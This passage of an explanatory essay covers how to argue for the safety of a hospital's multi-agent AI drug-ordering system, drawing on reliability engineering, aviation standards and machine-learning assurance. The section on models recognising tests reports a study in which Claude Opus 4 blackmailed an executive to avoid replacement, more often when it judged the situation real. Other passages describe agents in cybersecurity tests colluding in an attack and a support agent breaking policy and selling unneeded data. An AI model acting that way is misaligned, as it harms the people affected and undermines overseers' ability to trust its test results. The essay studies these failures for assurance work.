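|---|---|---|
| The record agent's summary | It omits an allergy, so neither agent has the information | Let the checking agent read the patient record directly |
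| The model | Both misread the same abbreviation | Choose a second model that tests show to have different weaknesses |
| The person who wrote their instructions | Both sets of instructions contain the same outdated dose limit | Have a pharmacist write the checking agent's instructions separately |
| The ordering agent's explanation | A plausible reason leads the checking agent to approve a bad order | Record a verdict before showing the explanation |

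The shared summary resembles one of Rausand's examples, in which two pressure sensors take their readings through the same pipe connection. If solids plug the connection, both sensors miss the high pressure, even if their designs differ. Engineers draw an obvious shared cause like this as a separate event in the fault tree, and use a beta factor only for the shared causes they can't list one by one. The hospital should treat the summary the same way. If omissions from the summary account for 15 of the 40 percentage points, direct access to the record would lower the rate from one in 230 to about one in 350, without a change of model.

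Many reliability engineers would call the effect of the explanation in the last row a cascade, because one component's failure causes another's, and would leave it out of the beta factor. The hospital still has to include it somewhere, since the patient receives the wrong drug either way.

The best second channel may be something other than a language model. Jones recommends diverse components that use different technologies, and a table of drug doses in ordinary software can't misread an abbreviation in a nurse's note. The table can have its own errors, but there is little reason to expect them on the same orders as the language model's errors.

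### Measuring the dependence

Separation between agents is also an assumption, and it failed in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests of July 2026. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with each other and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The hospital's agents have far fewer opportunities to communicate, but claiming that they fail independently still requires evidence that they exchange information only through the channels on the diagram.

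The hospital then needs to know what fraction of the ordering agent's harmful orders the checking agent approves. Planting errors, such as a dose ten times too high, and counting how many the checking agent catches can give a badly misleading estimate, because the ordering agent didn't make those errors. In the example, the checking agent might catch 95% of the planted errors and still approve 43% of the harmful orders that the ordering agent produces.

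A fair test of the checking agent uses the ordering agent's own mistakes. If the ordering agent errs once in 100 orders, 20,000 orders would contain about 200 harmful ones. If the checking agent approved 86 of those, its estimated miss rate would be 43%, give or take about seven percentage points. Clinicians would have to review both approved and rejected orders to find the harmful ones, which is a lot of work. Using a third language model for the review would be cheaper, but it could miss the errors that the hospital is looking for, as Kim and colleagues' results with judges show.

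Reactor operators took decades to collect their records of common-cause failures, whereas the hospital could collect its 200 harmful orders in about three weeks. But the hospital would have to repeat the measurement whenever either agent got a new model.

Common-cause analysis therefore transfers to AI agents fairly well. Analysts can still search for coupling factors and distinguish coincidence from shared cause, but they cannot start by assuming independence. The hospital's safety case can credit the checking agent only with the share of the ordering agent's own errors that it has been measured to catch. Until someone has measured that share, the cautious course is to take no credit.

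## Arguing from test results and operating history

The hospital could treat the four agents as a black box and count the harmful orders that come out, which would avoid many questions about which agent fails and why. This argument requires a great many orders, and future conditions have to resemble past ones, but it doesn't require contracts between the agents or an estimate of their shared blind spots.

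Engineers make this argument in two ways. In statistical testing, they run a system on inputs drawn at random from its operating profile (the situations it meets in use and how often each occurs) and count the failures. In a "proven in use" argument, they count the failures of a system already in use. IEC 61508 accepts such a history as an alternative to showing that the developers followed the standard. Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, recalls assessing one of these claims for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A company wanted to put its software in new American reactors and cited four or five decades of operation without a failure.

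### How much a clean record shows

Suppose that every order has the same probability p of being harmful, regardless of what happened to earlier orders. The probability that n orders are all harmless is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

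p ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. This is a weaker claim than a 95% probability that the system is good enough, although people often confuse the two.

Under this rule, even a long operating history supports only a modest claim. If Loebl's company had one installation that ran continuously for 45 years, the record would support a claim of at most one failure in 15 years. More installations would help, because their hours add up. The number of hours needed also depends on the required confidence. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* compares what two standards require to show a failure rate of one in 10 million hours. IEC 61508 requires 95% confidence, which takes 30 million failure-free hours, while ISO 26262 requires 70%, which takes 12 million.

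The hospital needs about 300,000 orders without a harmful one to show that at most one in 100,000 is harmful. At 1,000 orders a day, that takes 300 days. If the hospital grew to 2,000 orders a day, it would still take 150 days, and suppliers replace language models often. With a new model every 60 days, each version would handle 120,000 orders at the higher rate, and a perfect record would show only that at most one order in 40,000 is harmful, or one every 20 days.

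A good system can also fail this test. If exactly one order in 100,000 were harmful, the hospital would have a 5% chance of seeing 300,000 clean orders in a row. If one in a million were harmful, the chance would be 74%. After one harmful order, the hospital would need about 474,000 orders in total, with no second harmful order, to support the same claim.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's limit of one critical failure in a billion hours is far stricter. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

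In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated how long it would take to test for this. A computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once in ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for the first failure is still 114 years.

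Finding and fixing bugs doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to project how one program would improve as its programmers removed faults. The programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause errors most often show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

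Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record should lead someone to expect if they began with no opinion about the software. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand without failure. For the same odds over a billion hours, one needs to have already seen a billion hours without failure, or to have started with very strong grounds for confidence. Engineers can establish such grounds for a bridge by making it stronger than it needs to be, but software can still fail on one unusual combination of inputs.

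People have since cited the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini reject this reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and say that the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its owner can gather. By this standard, the hospital can readily gather enough evidence for its target. Butler and Finelli also made an exception for slow systems that people can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, even the one-in-a-billion target needs only about 1.3 years of testing.

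The hospital's agents come close to this exception. Many copies running in parallel could work through 300,000 old or invented cases, perhaps within days. But a clinician would have to decide which of the resulting orders are harmful, and at two minutes an order, that would take 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Littlewood and Strigini likewise argued in 2011 that once simulated tests are easy to run, most of the doubt shifts to the test set-up and whatever judges the answers.

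### Adding what the assessor already knows

Bayesian statistics can combine test results with other evidence, such as the quality of the design. The usual method starts with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few people can justify a prior in that much detail, and the result depends heavily on the prior when the tests find no failures. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes one or two statements about the failure rate that they can defend, then uses the least favourable prior that fits them.

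Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to self-driving cars. The assessor states a confidence θ, before any road test, that the failure rate is no higher than a design goal ε. For a clean record, the least favourable prior puts probability θ on ε itself and the rest just above the bound p that the assessor wants to show. After n clean trials, the confidence that the system meets the bound is

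θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues wanted 95% confidence that the cars would be at least as safe as human drivers, who had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. The design goal was one hundredth of that rate. The table gives their results, along with those from using the same formula for the hospital's bound of one in 100,000 and a goal of one in 10 million.

| Method | Clean miles for the car | Clean orders for the hospital |
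|---|---|---|
| Classical, as in the 3/n rule | 275 million | 300,000 |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% confident beforehand | 69 million | 75,000 |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10% confident beforehand | 476 million | 519,000 |

If the hospital were 90% confident before the trial that the agents send fewer than one harmful order in 10 million, it could finish the trial in 38 days, before the next model arrived. But nothing known about language models justifies that confidence. Zhao and colleagues look for justification partly in simple safety subsystems that engineers can check by conventional means. In the hospital, it would have to come from ordinary software outside the agents.

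The same method can give a new version some credit for the old version's record. Suppose the old version of a car has driven the 69 million clean miles it needed. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the old version's because the assessor had 90% confidence that the old version met its design goal, but knows only that the new one is probably no worse. An 80% confidence that the next model is no worse would therefore be of little use to the hospital.

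Past successes also build confidence slowly. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had worked n times out of n. If we start with no opinion about how often the method works, the probability that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If ten model updates in a row had gone well, the hospital should still allow a one-in-twelve chance that the eleventh would fail, and even that figure assumes the updates are alike.

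Evidence can lose much of its value when operating conditions change, even if the system stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that had driven safely in winter and now had to drive in summer. Although the assessor was 90% confident that summer was no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 safe winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software changes for future work.

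### Whether agents meet the conditions

All these calculations depend on conditions that are easy to overlook. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) listed the conditions for theirs in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* because developers kept asking to "put in the numbers" from their logs. The system has to keep the same failure probability and meet the same distribution of inputs, the outcome of each trial has to be independent of the others, and somebody has to notice every failure.

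The hospital's system keeps changing. A new model resets the count, and smaller changes may too, depending on how a new system is defined. The agents' memory is a problem even between updates. Ladkin and Littlewood accept software that uses memory during a task if it returns to a known starting state afterwards, as many reactor protection systems do. The hospital could meet this condition by clearing the agents' notes after every order, but the agents could then no longer use those notes on later orders.

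Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the future distribution of inputs must be identical to the past one, not just similar. Some software has a maintenance mode that a particular input switches on. A customer whose equipment occasionally sends that input will see failures that never appeared in the supplier's records, even if every other input matches. The hospital's inputs can change in more ordinary ways. Its 300,000 clean orders might all have come from adult wards, before a new children's ward began supplying 2% of the orders. If one in 1,000 of the children's orders is harmful, the ward alone produces one harmful order in 50,000 overall, twice the rate the hospital thought it had ruled out.

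Independence fails when one difficult situation produces several trials. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list causes including runs of similar inputs and an early failure that corrupts the software's internal state. In the hospital, one patient may need ten orders, all based on the same misleading record. If each patient's orders are either all right or all wrong, 300,000 orders from 30,000 patients count as only 30,000 independent trials, and the bound is one in 10,000.

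Salako and Zhao find cases where a clean record gives less confidence than a record with some failures, though they don't find that assuming independence is always too optimistic. They also warn that if an assessor starts with too little confidence in a system, successful testing can eventually reduce that confidence. A system whose failures are rare but arrive in clusters might also produce a very long clean run.

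The last condition, that somebody notices every failure, is probably the hardest for agents to meet. A harmful order looks like any other order, and a patient who gets worse may have been getting worse anyway. If the hospital's staff notice half of the harmful orders, a clean log of 300,000 orders supports a bound of only one in 50,000, and if they notice none, it supports no bound at all. Analog Devices mentions that users don't report minor hardware failures and that redundant parts hide each other's failures. A pharmacist who corrects doses without reporting them would also keep failures out of the hospital's log.

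A log also needs to record what kind of failure occurred. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a car's safety monitor, which can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. They found that records that don't distinguish the two can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. The hospital's checking agent can also fail in two ways, by approving a harmful order or by rejecting a good one. Interventions also make the records harder to interpret, because a safe outcome after the car brakes doesn't show that it needed to brake, and a patient's recovery after a pharmacist changes an order doesn't show whether the original was harmful.

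### Five mismatches with classical testing

Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, reviewed 262 papers on checking AI agents and related systems. They describe five ways agents depart from the assumptions of simple, component-focused testing.

| Mismatch | Classical assumption | What happens with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Determinacy | Repeating a test gives the same or an equivalent result | The same starting point can lead to different trajectories |
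| Decomposition | Tests of components and a limited set of interactions support claims about the whole | Failures often arise between models, memory, tools and people |
| Specification | Engineers can state requirements as exact inputs and outputs | Goals such as "escalate appropriately" depend on context |
| Environment | Testers can hold operating conditions steady | Data, outside services and people's responses keep changing |
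| Temporal | Engineers establish correctness before release | Behaviour drifts with memory, updates and new ways of working |

Counting failures of the whole system avoids the second mismatch, and the first matters little because statistics can account for chance. The other three correspond closely to the conditions that agents struggle to meet. A vague specification makes failures hard to recognise, a changing environment alters the operating profile, and drift means the hospital is no longer testing the same system.

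Little research focuses on whether test results stay valid over time. Mirto and colleagues classed only 14 of the 262 papers as mainly about this question, and 105 as mainly about behaviour. One reviewer did the screening, and the counts measure how much has been published, not how good it is.

### How many failures a log can hide

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) gives some idea of how badly an ordinary success score can undercount failures by customer-service agents. Huang examined 456 published runs from the τ²-bench benchmark. In each run, one agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped a simulated telecom customer. Huang added checking methods one at a time and counted the runs that at least one of them had flagged.

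| Method added | What it looks for | Runs flagged so far |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own score | A wrong final outcome | 231 |
| Rule checker | A breach of the company's written policy | 391 |
| Support checker | An action that the agent's own information doesn't justify | 401 |
| Early-warning monitor | Signs that a run will end in failure | 407 |

The rule checker made the largest difference. Company policy forbade the agent from restoring a phone line once the agent had read that the customer's contract had ended. This came up in 32 runs, and the agent restored the line in 30. The benchmark counted 22 of those 30 runs as successes because it checked only the outcome.

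Some failures did not break any rule. In one run the agent twice read that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told the customer that plenty was left, and then sold them an extra gigabyte for $2. The rule checker passed the sale because the top-up was within the permitted size and the agent had checked the price. The support checker flagged it because the only reason to sell more data would have been that the customer had run out.

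The early-warning monitor added little, and the six extra runs it flagged may be false alarms. Huang trained it on the benchmark's scores, so it learned to predict what the benchmark already counted as failure. It caught 161 of the 231 runs that the benchmark had scored as failures and none of the 30 forbidden restorations. A monitor trained on the hospital's incident reports could have the same problem, because it would learn nothing about harmful orders that nobody reported.

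The total of 407 isn't a count of serious failures, since many of the breaches were skipped diagnostic steps. Huang left out a formatting rule that the agent broke in 452 runs. The remaining 49 runs are not evidence of compliance, because each method checks for one kind of failure and a run can contain a kind that none of them covers. For example, an agent might reach a bad decision from true facts that someone selected to mislead it. Only an independent audit of the 49 runs, or a new kind of check, could show whether they were acceptable.

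The 3/n rule gives a weaker bound when trials overlap, as they do in Huang's data. In 456 runs, the agent never broke the rule against making more than one tool call in a message. If those runs were independent, the bound on its violation rate would be 0.66%. But the benchmark contains only 114 tasks, each repeated four times, and counting each task as one independent trial raises the bound to 2.6%.

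These runs involve a single agent, an old model and an invented customer, so the failure rates are weak evidence about the hospital. The undercounting would probably occur there too, since a count of completed orders would include the penicillin sent to an allergic patient.

### Models that recognise a test

Statistical testing assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. A language model may break this assumption because, unlike a valve, it can sometimes tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

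Recognising a test matters for safety only if the model then acts differently. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Opus 4 a fictional job in which it learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. They told the model to consider whether the situation was a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. The runs were grouped by the model's own statements, so the result doesn't prove that its belief caused the difference, and newer models have since replaced Opus 4. But the gap is large enough to cast doubt on a clean test record.

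The ordering agent might treat a patient called "Test Patient 14", with unusually tidy notes, differently from a real one, even though it has no obvious reason to deceive anyone. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference. A trial on live records in the usual format, with the agents' orders held back, would avoid this problem. Operating history has an advantage over testing here because it consists of real orders, which are what the hospital wants to know about.

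### Waymo's driverless miles

Waymo's driverless taxis, which run in American cities, have the strongest operating history of any system that relies on machine learning. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues put Waymo's total at more than 20 million autonomous miles. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo has since analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The analysis is the company's own, but it draws on far more evidence than is available for office agents.

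Waymo also comes much closer to meeting the conditions. People notice an injury crash, and the car's sensors record it. The company chooses where its cars drive, so it has some control over the operating profile. Crashes of different cars on different streets are mostly separate events, although a shared software fault could connect them. Human drivers have enough injury crashes to provide a baseline, so Waymo can compare its injury crash rate with theirs instead of relying on a record with no such crashes.

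Waymo falls furthest short on the condition that the system stay the same, because developers keep updating self-driving software. The 82% is therefore an average over the period, and the newest version could be better or worse. Waymo's volume partly makes up for this. It gives more than half a million rides a week, so a new version could complete over four million in 60 days, while the hospital would collect 120,000 orders in that time.

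Even this record is too small for a precise comparison of fatal events, because 270 million miles would include only about three at the human rate that Zhao and colleagues used. A good average can also hide a weakness in an unusual situation. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, so a count of injury crashes would have missed the problem.

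An office agent that misstates a figure in a report leaves no obvious sign of the error, and its employer probably doesn't know how often staff used to make the same mistake. The hospital can detect errors more easily than most offices because a pharmacist sees every order. It could have clinicians audit a random sample of orders. Before the agents take over, it could also measure how often its doctors send harmful ones.

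## Arguing from how the system was built and how changes are managed

Rushby's *Explaining Certification* reports that the Airbus A320 family has flown about 100 million hours without a catastrophic software failure. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, that record alone gives only about a 9% chance of no such failure in the billion hours the fleet might still fly.

Airlines have better grounds for confidence because they also know how the makers wrote the software. In a process argument, the developers claim that their methods keep faults out or find them early, and that they repeat the relevant work whenever something changes. The hospital could make these claims for the ordinary software it wrote, but its agents depend on models that somebody else trained.

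### Grades of rigour

DO-178C grades avionics software by the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. The grade determines how many objectives the developer must meet and how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition that can change a decision by itself |
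| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set coverage of the code |

The Level A requirement is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Suppose the hospital's submission software refuses an order if the dose is too high, if the drug conflicts with a coded allergy, or if the record has changed since the agent read it. These three conditions have eight combinations, but MC/DC needs only four tests. In one test, no condition holds and the software accepts the order. In each of the other three, a single condition holds and the software refuses the order. As the number of conditions grows, MC/DC needs a smaller share of the combinations. LDRA's *DO-178C Structural Coverage Analysis* gives an example with six conditions, where seven tests are enough for 64 combinations.

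Engineers have to derive these tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests exercise. Rushby (2011) explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that this also checks the requirements. The tests leave some branches of the code unexecuted if the requirements are too vague or if the program contains code that no requirement calls for.

Traceability links each requirement for the aircraft to requirements for the software, and links those to particular lines of code and to tests. An engineer can follow the links forwards to find the code that meets a requirement, or backwards to find out why a line of code exists.

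Other industries also match rigour to consequences. Carmakers using ISO 26262 set the integrity level from how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. IEC 61508 has four integrity levels. For equipment that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, level 1 means failing on fewer than one demand in 10, and level 4 on fewer than one in 10,000. Engineers can use records of how often parts fail to calculate whether hardware meets these figures, but for software the standard mostly recommends methods for each level.

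### Rigour doesn't give a failure rate

Aviation's limit is one in a billion flight hours for catastrophic failures and one in 10 million for hazardous ones, so the target for Level A software is 100 times stricter than the target for Level B. But Level A adds only two objectives, one for MC/DC and one for code that the compiler adds, along with more checking by independent people. Nobody has shown that this extra work makes failures 100 times rarer. Rushby calls it a conundrum that the objectives all concern correctness while the targets are failure rates.

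Littlewood, Rushby and Strigini, in *Evaluating the Assessment of S/W Fault-Freeness*, suggest that following a standard provides evidence that the software has no faults at all. Software without faults never fails, however long it runs. If c is the probability that the software is faultless, and p is its hourly failure rate if it isn't, then

P(no failure in n hours) = c + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ

With c = 0.9, the chance of no failure stays above 90% for any number of hours. This would explain how a good process can support confidence that no practical amount of testing could. But Littlewood and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis, and there is no agreed way to turn 71 completed objectives into a value for c.

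For an agent, c is effectively zero, because nobody would claim that a language model never makes mistakes. Only the part of the formula that depends on p remains, and the hospital has to estimate p by testing. For a short program that checks doses against a table, c could be quite high, so process evidence is worth much more.

Aviation's safety record is the best evidence that the process works. When Rushby wrote in 2011, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error. He thought factors outside the standard might deserve some of the credit. Investigators study every accident, a few experienced companies build most of the systems, and aircraft designs change in steps 10 or 20 years apart. A company that builds agents on a model released last month could complete the same paperwork without any of these advantages.

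The record has also worsened since then. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The software met its requirements, which were themselves dangerous. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) had reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C and found that it relies fundamentally on the system requirements and on a separate safety process. If either is wrong, developers can meet every DO-178C objective and still produce unsafe software.

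### Where tracing stops

An engineer at the hospital can trace the rule "refuse any dose above the maximum" to a few lines of the submission software and their tests. The ordering agent has a similar rule, "never propose a drug that conflicts with a recorded allergy". The engineer can trace this one to a sentence in the agent's instructions, but not to any known group of the billions of numbers that training produced. The sentence makes the right behaviour more likely, but other text in the input can outweigh it. Lee and colleagues observe that engineers may be unable to trace an AI system's safety-relevant behaviour to anything in its design.

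Code coverage doesn't help either. A language model runs much the same code on every input, so testing it on a single order could run nearly all of that code and reveal almost nothing about how the model would handle the next order.

In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) start from the idea that the training data encode a model's requirements. Engineers can therefore trace a safety requirement to the data and the tests, even if they can't trace it through the model.

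### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS comes from the University of York and has six stages, each with its own GSN pattern. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) independently applies AMLAS to a car's emergency braking system for pedestrians and counts 34 pieces of evidence that the process produces. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the stages with a camera system that recognises stop signs.

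1. **Scope.** The team works out what the component must do to keep the whole car safe. Within 80 metres of a stop sign, it must detect the sign in 95% of video frames and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. It must report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames.
2. **Requirements for the model.** The team turns these into something it can measure in a model. It chooses a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which must hold across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign.
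3. **Data.** The team specifies, collects and checks the data. Its images come from Germany, so it removes signs that British roads don't have, and it adds synthetic images of heavy rain. It also sets aside verification data that the developers never see.
4. **Learning.** The developers train many candidate models, log their decisions, and choose the model with the best balance between missed signs and false detections.
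5. **Verification.** Independent testers try the chosen model on difficult cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. They add mathematical proofs where these are feasible.
6. **Deployment.** The team installs the model in the car, repeats the tests and sets up monitoring. The car's computer needs a compressed version of the model, which may perform worse than the original.

The translation in the second stage matters a lot because mean average precision combines missed signs, false detections and position errors in one number, so a model might reach 0.90 and still miss too many signs. Paterson and colleagues therefore expect the team to show that the threshold satisfies all three original requirements.

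The third stage depends on being able to list how the inputs vary. In the stop-sign example, six features with three or four settings each give 1,728 combinations, and the team needs images of every one that could occur. Nobody could write a similar list for all the ways a nurse might describe a patient. Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with traditional machine learning, such as image classifiers, not large language models.

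Most companies that use agents also buy their models, which puts part of AMLAS out of their reach.

| Stage | What the hospital can do | What only the supplier can do |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Derive each agent's duties from the hazards | Nothing |
| Requirements | Set measurable limits, such as a maximum rate of missed allergies | Nothing |
| Data | Build test and verification sets from past orders | Show what the training data contain |
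| Learning | Log how it wrote and chose the agents' instructions | Log how it trained the model |
| Verification | Test the agents on cases that the authors of the instructions haven't seen | Prove properties of the model, unless it releases the weights |
| Deployment | Test and monitor the assembled system | Check the computers that run a hosted model |

The missing information about training data can matter a great deal, because without it users have to guess where a model is weak. Hawkins and colleagues mention a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from male patients. A hospital that knew this could test the model especially carefully on women.

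The hospital can still apply the principles of the fourth and fifth stages when it writes instructions. It might try 20 versions of the ordering agent's instructions on the same 500 cases and keep the version with the best score. That score would probably overstate how well the version performs on other cases, because it may suit those 500 by luck. The hospital would therefore need to test the chosen version on cases that played no part in the choice.

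### SACE and the system around the model

AMLAS covers only the learned component. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, cover the system around it in eight stages:

1. Define the operating context.
2. Identify hazardous scenarios.
3. Define a concept of safe operation.
4. Derive safety requirements.
5. Justify the design.
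6. Manage hazardous failures that the design could introduce.
7. Plan for operation outside the intended context.
8. Verify the system.

Engineers derive requirements at each level of detail, and each requirement must trace to the level above. When they reach a learned component, they switch to AMLAS.

SACE describes a hazardous scenario as a situation combined with a decision. An example for the hospital is "a nurse has added a penicillin allergy since the summary, and the ordering agent proposes penicillin". A description of the operating context can also be too coarse. In the guidance's example of a driverless shuttle bus, "people" isn't detailed enough, because children and adults differ in ways that affect safety. Making the same distinction would have led the hospital to notice the adult dose limits in its submission software.

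The guidance covers a single autonomous system and leaves out the extra problems that arise when several systems collaborate. The hospital could treat its four agents as sub-systems of one system, which would make the messages between them part of the design. The hospital would still need its own way to analyse messages written in prose.

Safety engineers differ over how much of this has to be new. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, in *The Safety of Autonomy*, say that autonomy does not subvert existing safety processes, although engineers must supplement them. But SCSWG's *Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Engineered Complex Systems* (2026) says that traditional tools can't adequately analyse complex systems. The hospital can use the existing processes down to the requirements for each agent. Below that level there is nothing to trace, so evidence from tests has to replace tracing,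 not just supplement it.

### What counts as a change

Aircraft software stays the same after certification until somebody decides to change it. Engineers then do a change impact analysis, following the trace links from the changed item to everything that depends on it. This saves work because they redo only the affected reviews, tests and parts of the safety case.

If the hospital corrects one maximum dose in its table, the links lead to only a few claims and tests, but if it gives the ordering agent a new model, they lead to so many claims that the analysis rules out few of them as unaffected.

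A change of model is also only one of the changes that can alter what the agents do.

| Change | Who or what can cause it | How the hospital can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier, perhaps without notice | A fixed version from the supplier, and regular repeat tests |
| Instructions | Anyone with permission to edit them | A record of every edit |
| Tool | The tool's owner, for example by updating a drug database | Checks on the tool's version and output |
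| Memory | The agents, during ordinary work | A comparison of stored notes over time |
| New agent | Staff, or another agent | A log kept by the software that starts agents |

The number of configurations grows quickly. If each of the four agents can run any of three model versions, there are 3⁴ = 81 configurations. Two possible sets of instructions for each agent raise this to 6⁴ = 1,296, and a fifth agent with the same choices raises it to 7,776. Testing just the 81 configurations on 300,000 orders each, at 1,000 orders a day, would take more than 66 years. If agents can start other agents and write their instructions, the hospital can't even list the configurations.

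### Approving changes in advance

Makers of medical devices that use AI have a similar problem, because they want to keep improving a model after regulators approve it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and includes an assessment of their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

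A change plan works well when the manufacturer knows what will change, for example when it will retrain a scan-reading model on images from another type of scanner. A plan to install the supplier's next model is much weaker, because the hospital can set the tests that the new model must pass but can't say how it will differ from the old one. The hospital could at least limit the plan to updates that leave the agents' tasks, tools and permissions unchanged.

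### Linking claims to live measurements

Some changes happen unannounced, so some safety cases include measurements that could show a claim has stopped being true. UL 4600, the standard for self-driving vehicles, calls these safety performance indicators. Each one is tied to a particular claim and has a threshold. Crossing it casts doubt on the claim even if nobody has been hurt. The hospital could claim that the record agent's summaries include at least 99.9% of coded allergies, and have ordinary software compare the summaries with the records every day.

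Denney, Pai and Habli proposed in 2015 that the whole safety case should change in response to such data. In their dynamic safety case, engineers identify the main sources of doubt, monitor the system for evidence about them, analyse how the evidence affects their confidence, and respond by changing the system or the argument. Paterson and colleagues describe a later version by Denney and Pai that links the indicators to recovery actions for an uncrewed aircraft that uses neural networks to taxi.

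Indicators only measure hazards that somebody has already identified. Paterson and colleagues also describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer. Its use in clinics revealed that it could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard missing from the original analysis.

More recently, researchers have tried to automate updates to the safety case. Lee and colleagues describe a proposal by Cârlan and colleagues to link claims about advanced AI systems to live metrics. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Xiaofei Zhao ties each safety claim to a cryptographic hash, a code that changes if anyone alters the file. Software then combines the claims about the components and blocks any release that violates the safety policy.

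This would be useful for instructions and tools, but the hospital can't compute the hash of a model it reaches only through a supplier's website or interface. The rules for combining claims also need care. In one of Zhao's examples, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote together, and the pair receives the lower score, 0.6. But if the scores were success rates for two agents that both had to be right, and the agents never failed on the same input, the pair would succeed only 40% of the time.

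### Freezing, limiting or expiring

The simplest response to change is to freeze the configuration. The hospital fixes the model versions, locks the instructions and clears the agents' memory after each order, so that its evidence still applies to the system it runs. This is easiest with models on its own computers, because a supplier can withdraw a hosted version. But a frozen system becomes outdated as new drugs appear, wards open and attackers find new weaknesses.

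Alternatively, the hospital could argue that every configuration on an approved list is safe, and have ordinary software refuse to run any other. Nine well-chosen combinations out of the 81 are enough to test every version of each agent with every version of every other agent. Those tests could reveal a problem between two particular versions, but might miss one that occurs only when three or four particular versions run together. A simpler option is to approve only complete sets of four versions, so if the hospital approves three sets, it has three configurations to test.

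The remaining option is to make claims expire when their indicators cross a threshold. This can catch changes that the hospital doesn't control, but counting harmful orders is too slow. Suppose the hospital normally has three harmful orders a month and withdraws its safety claim if it counts seven in a month. If the rate doubled, the count would have only about a 39% chance of reaching seven in the next month, even if staff noticed every harmful order.

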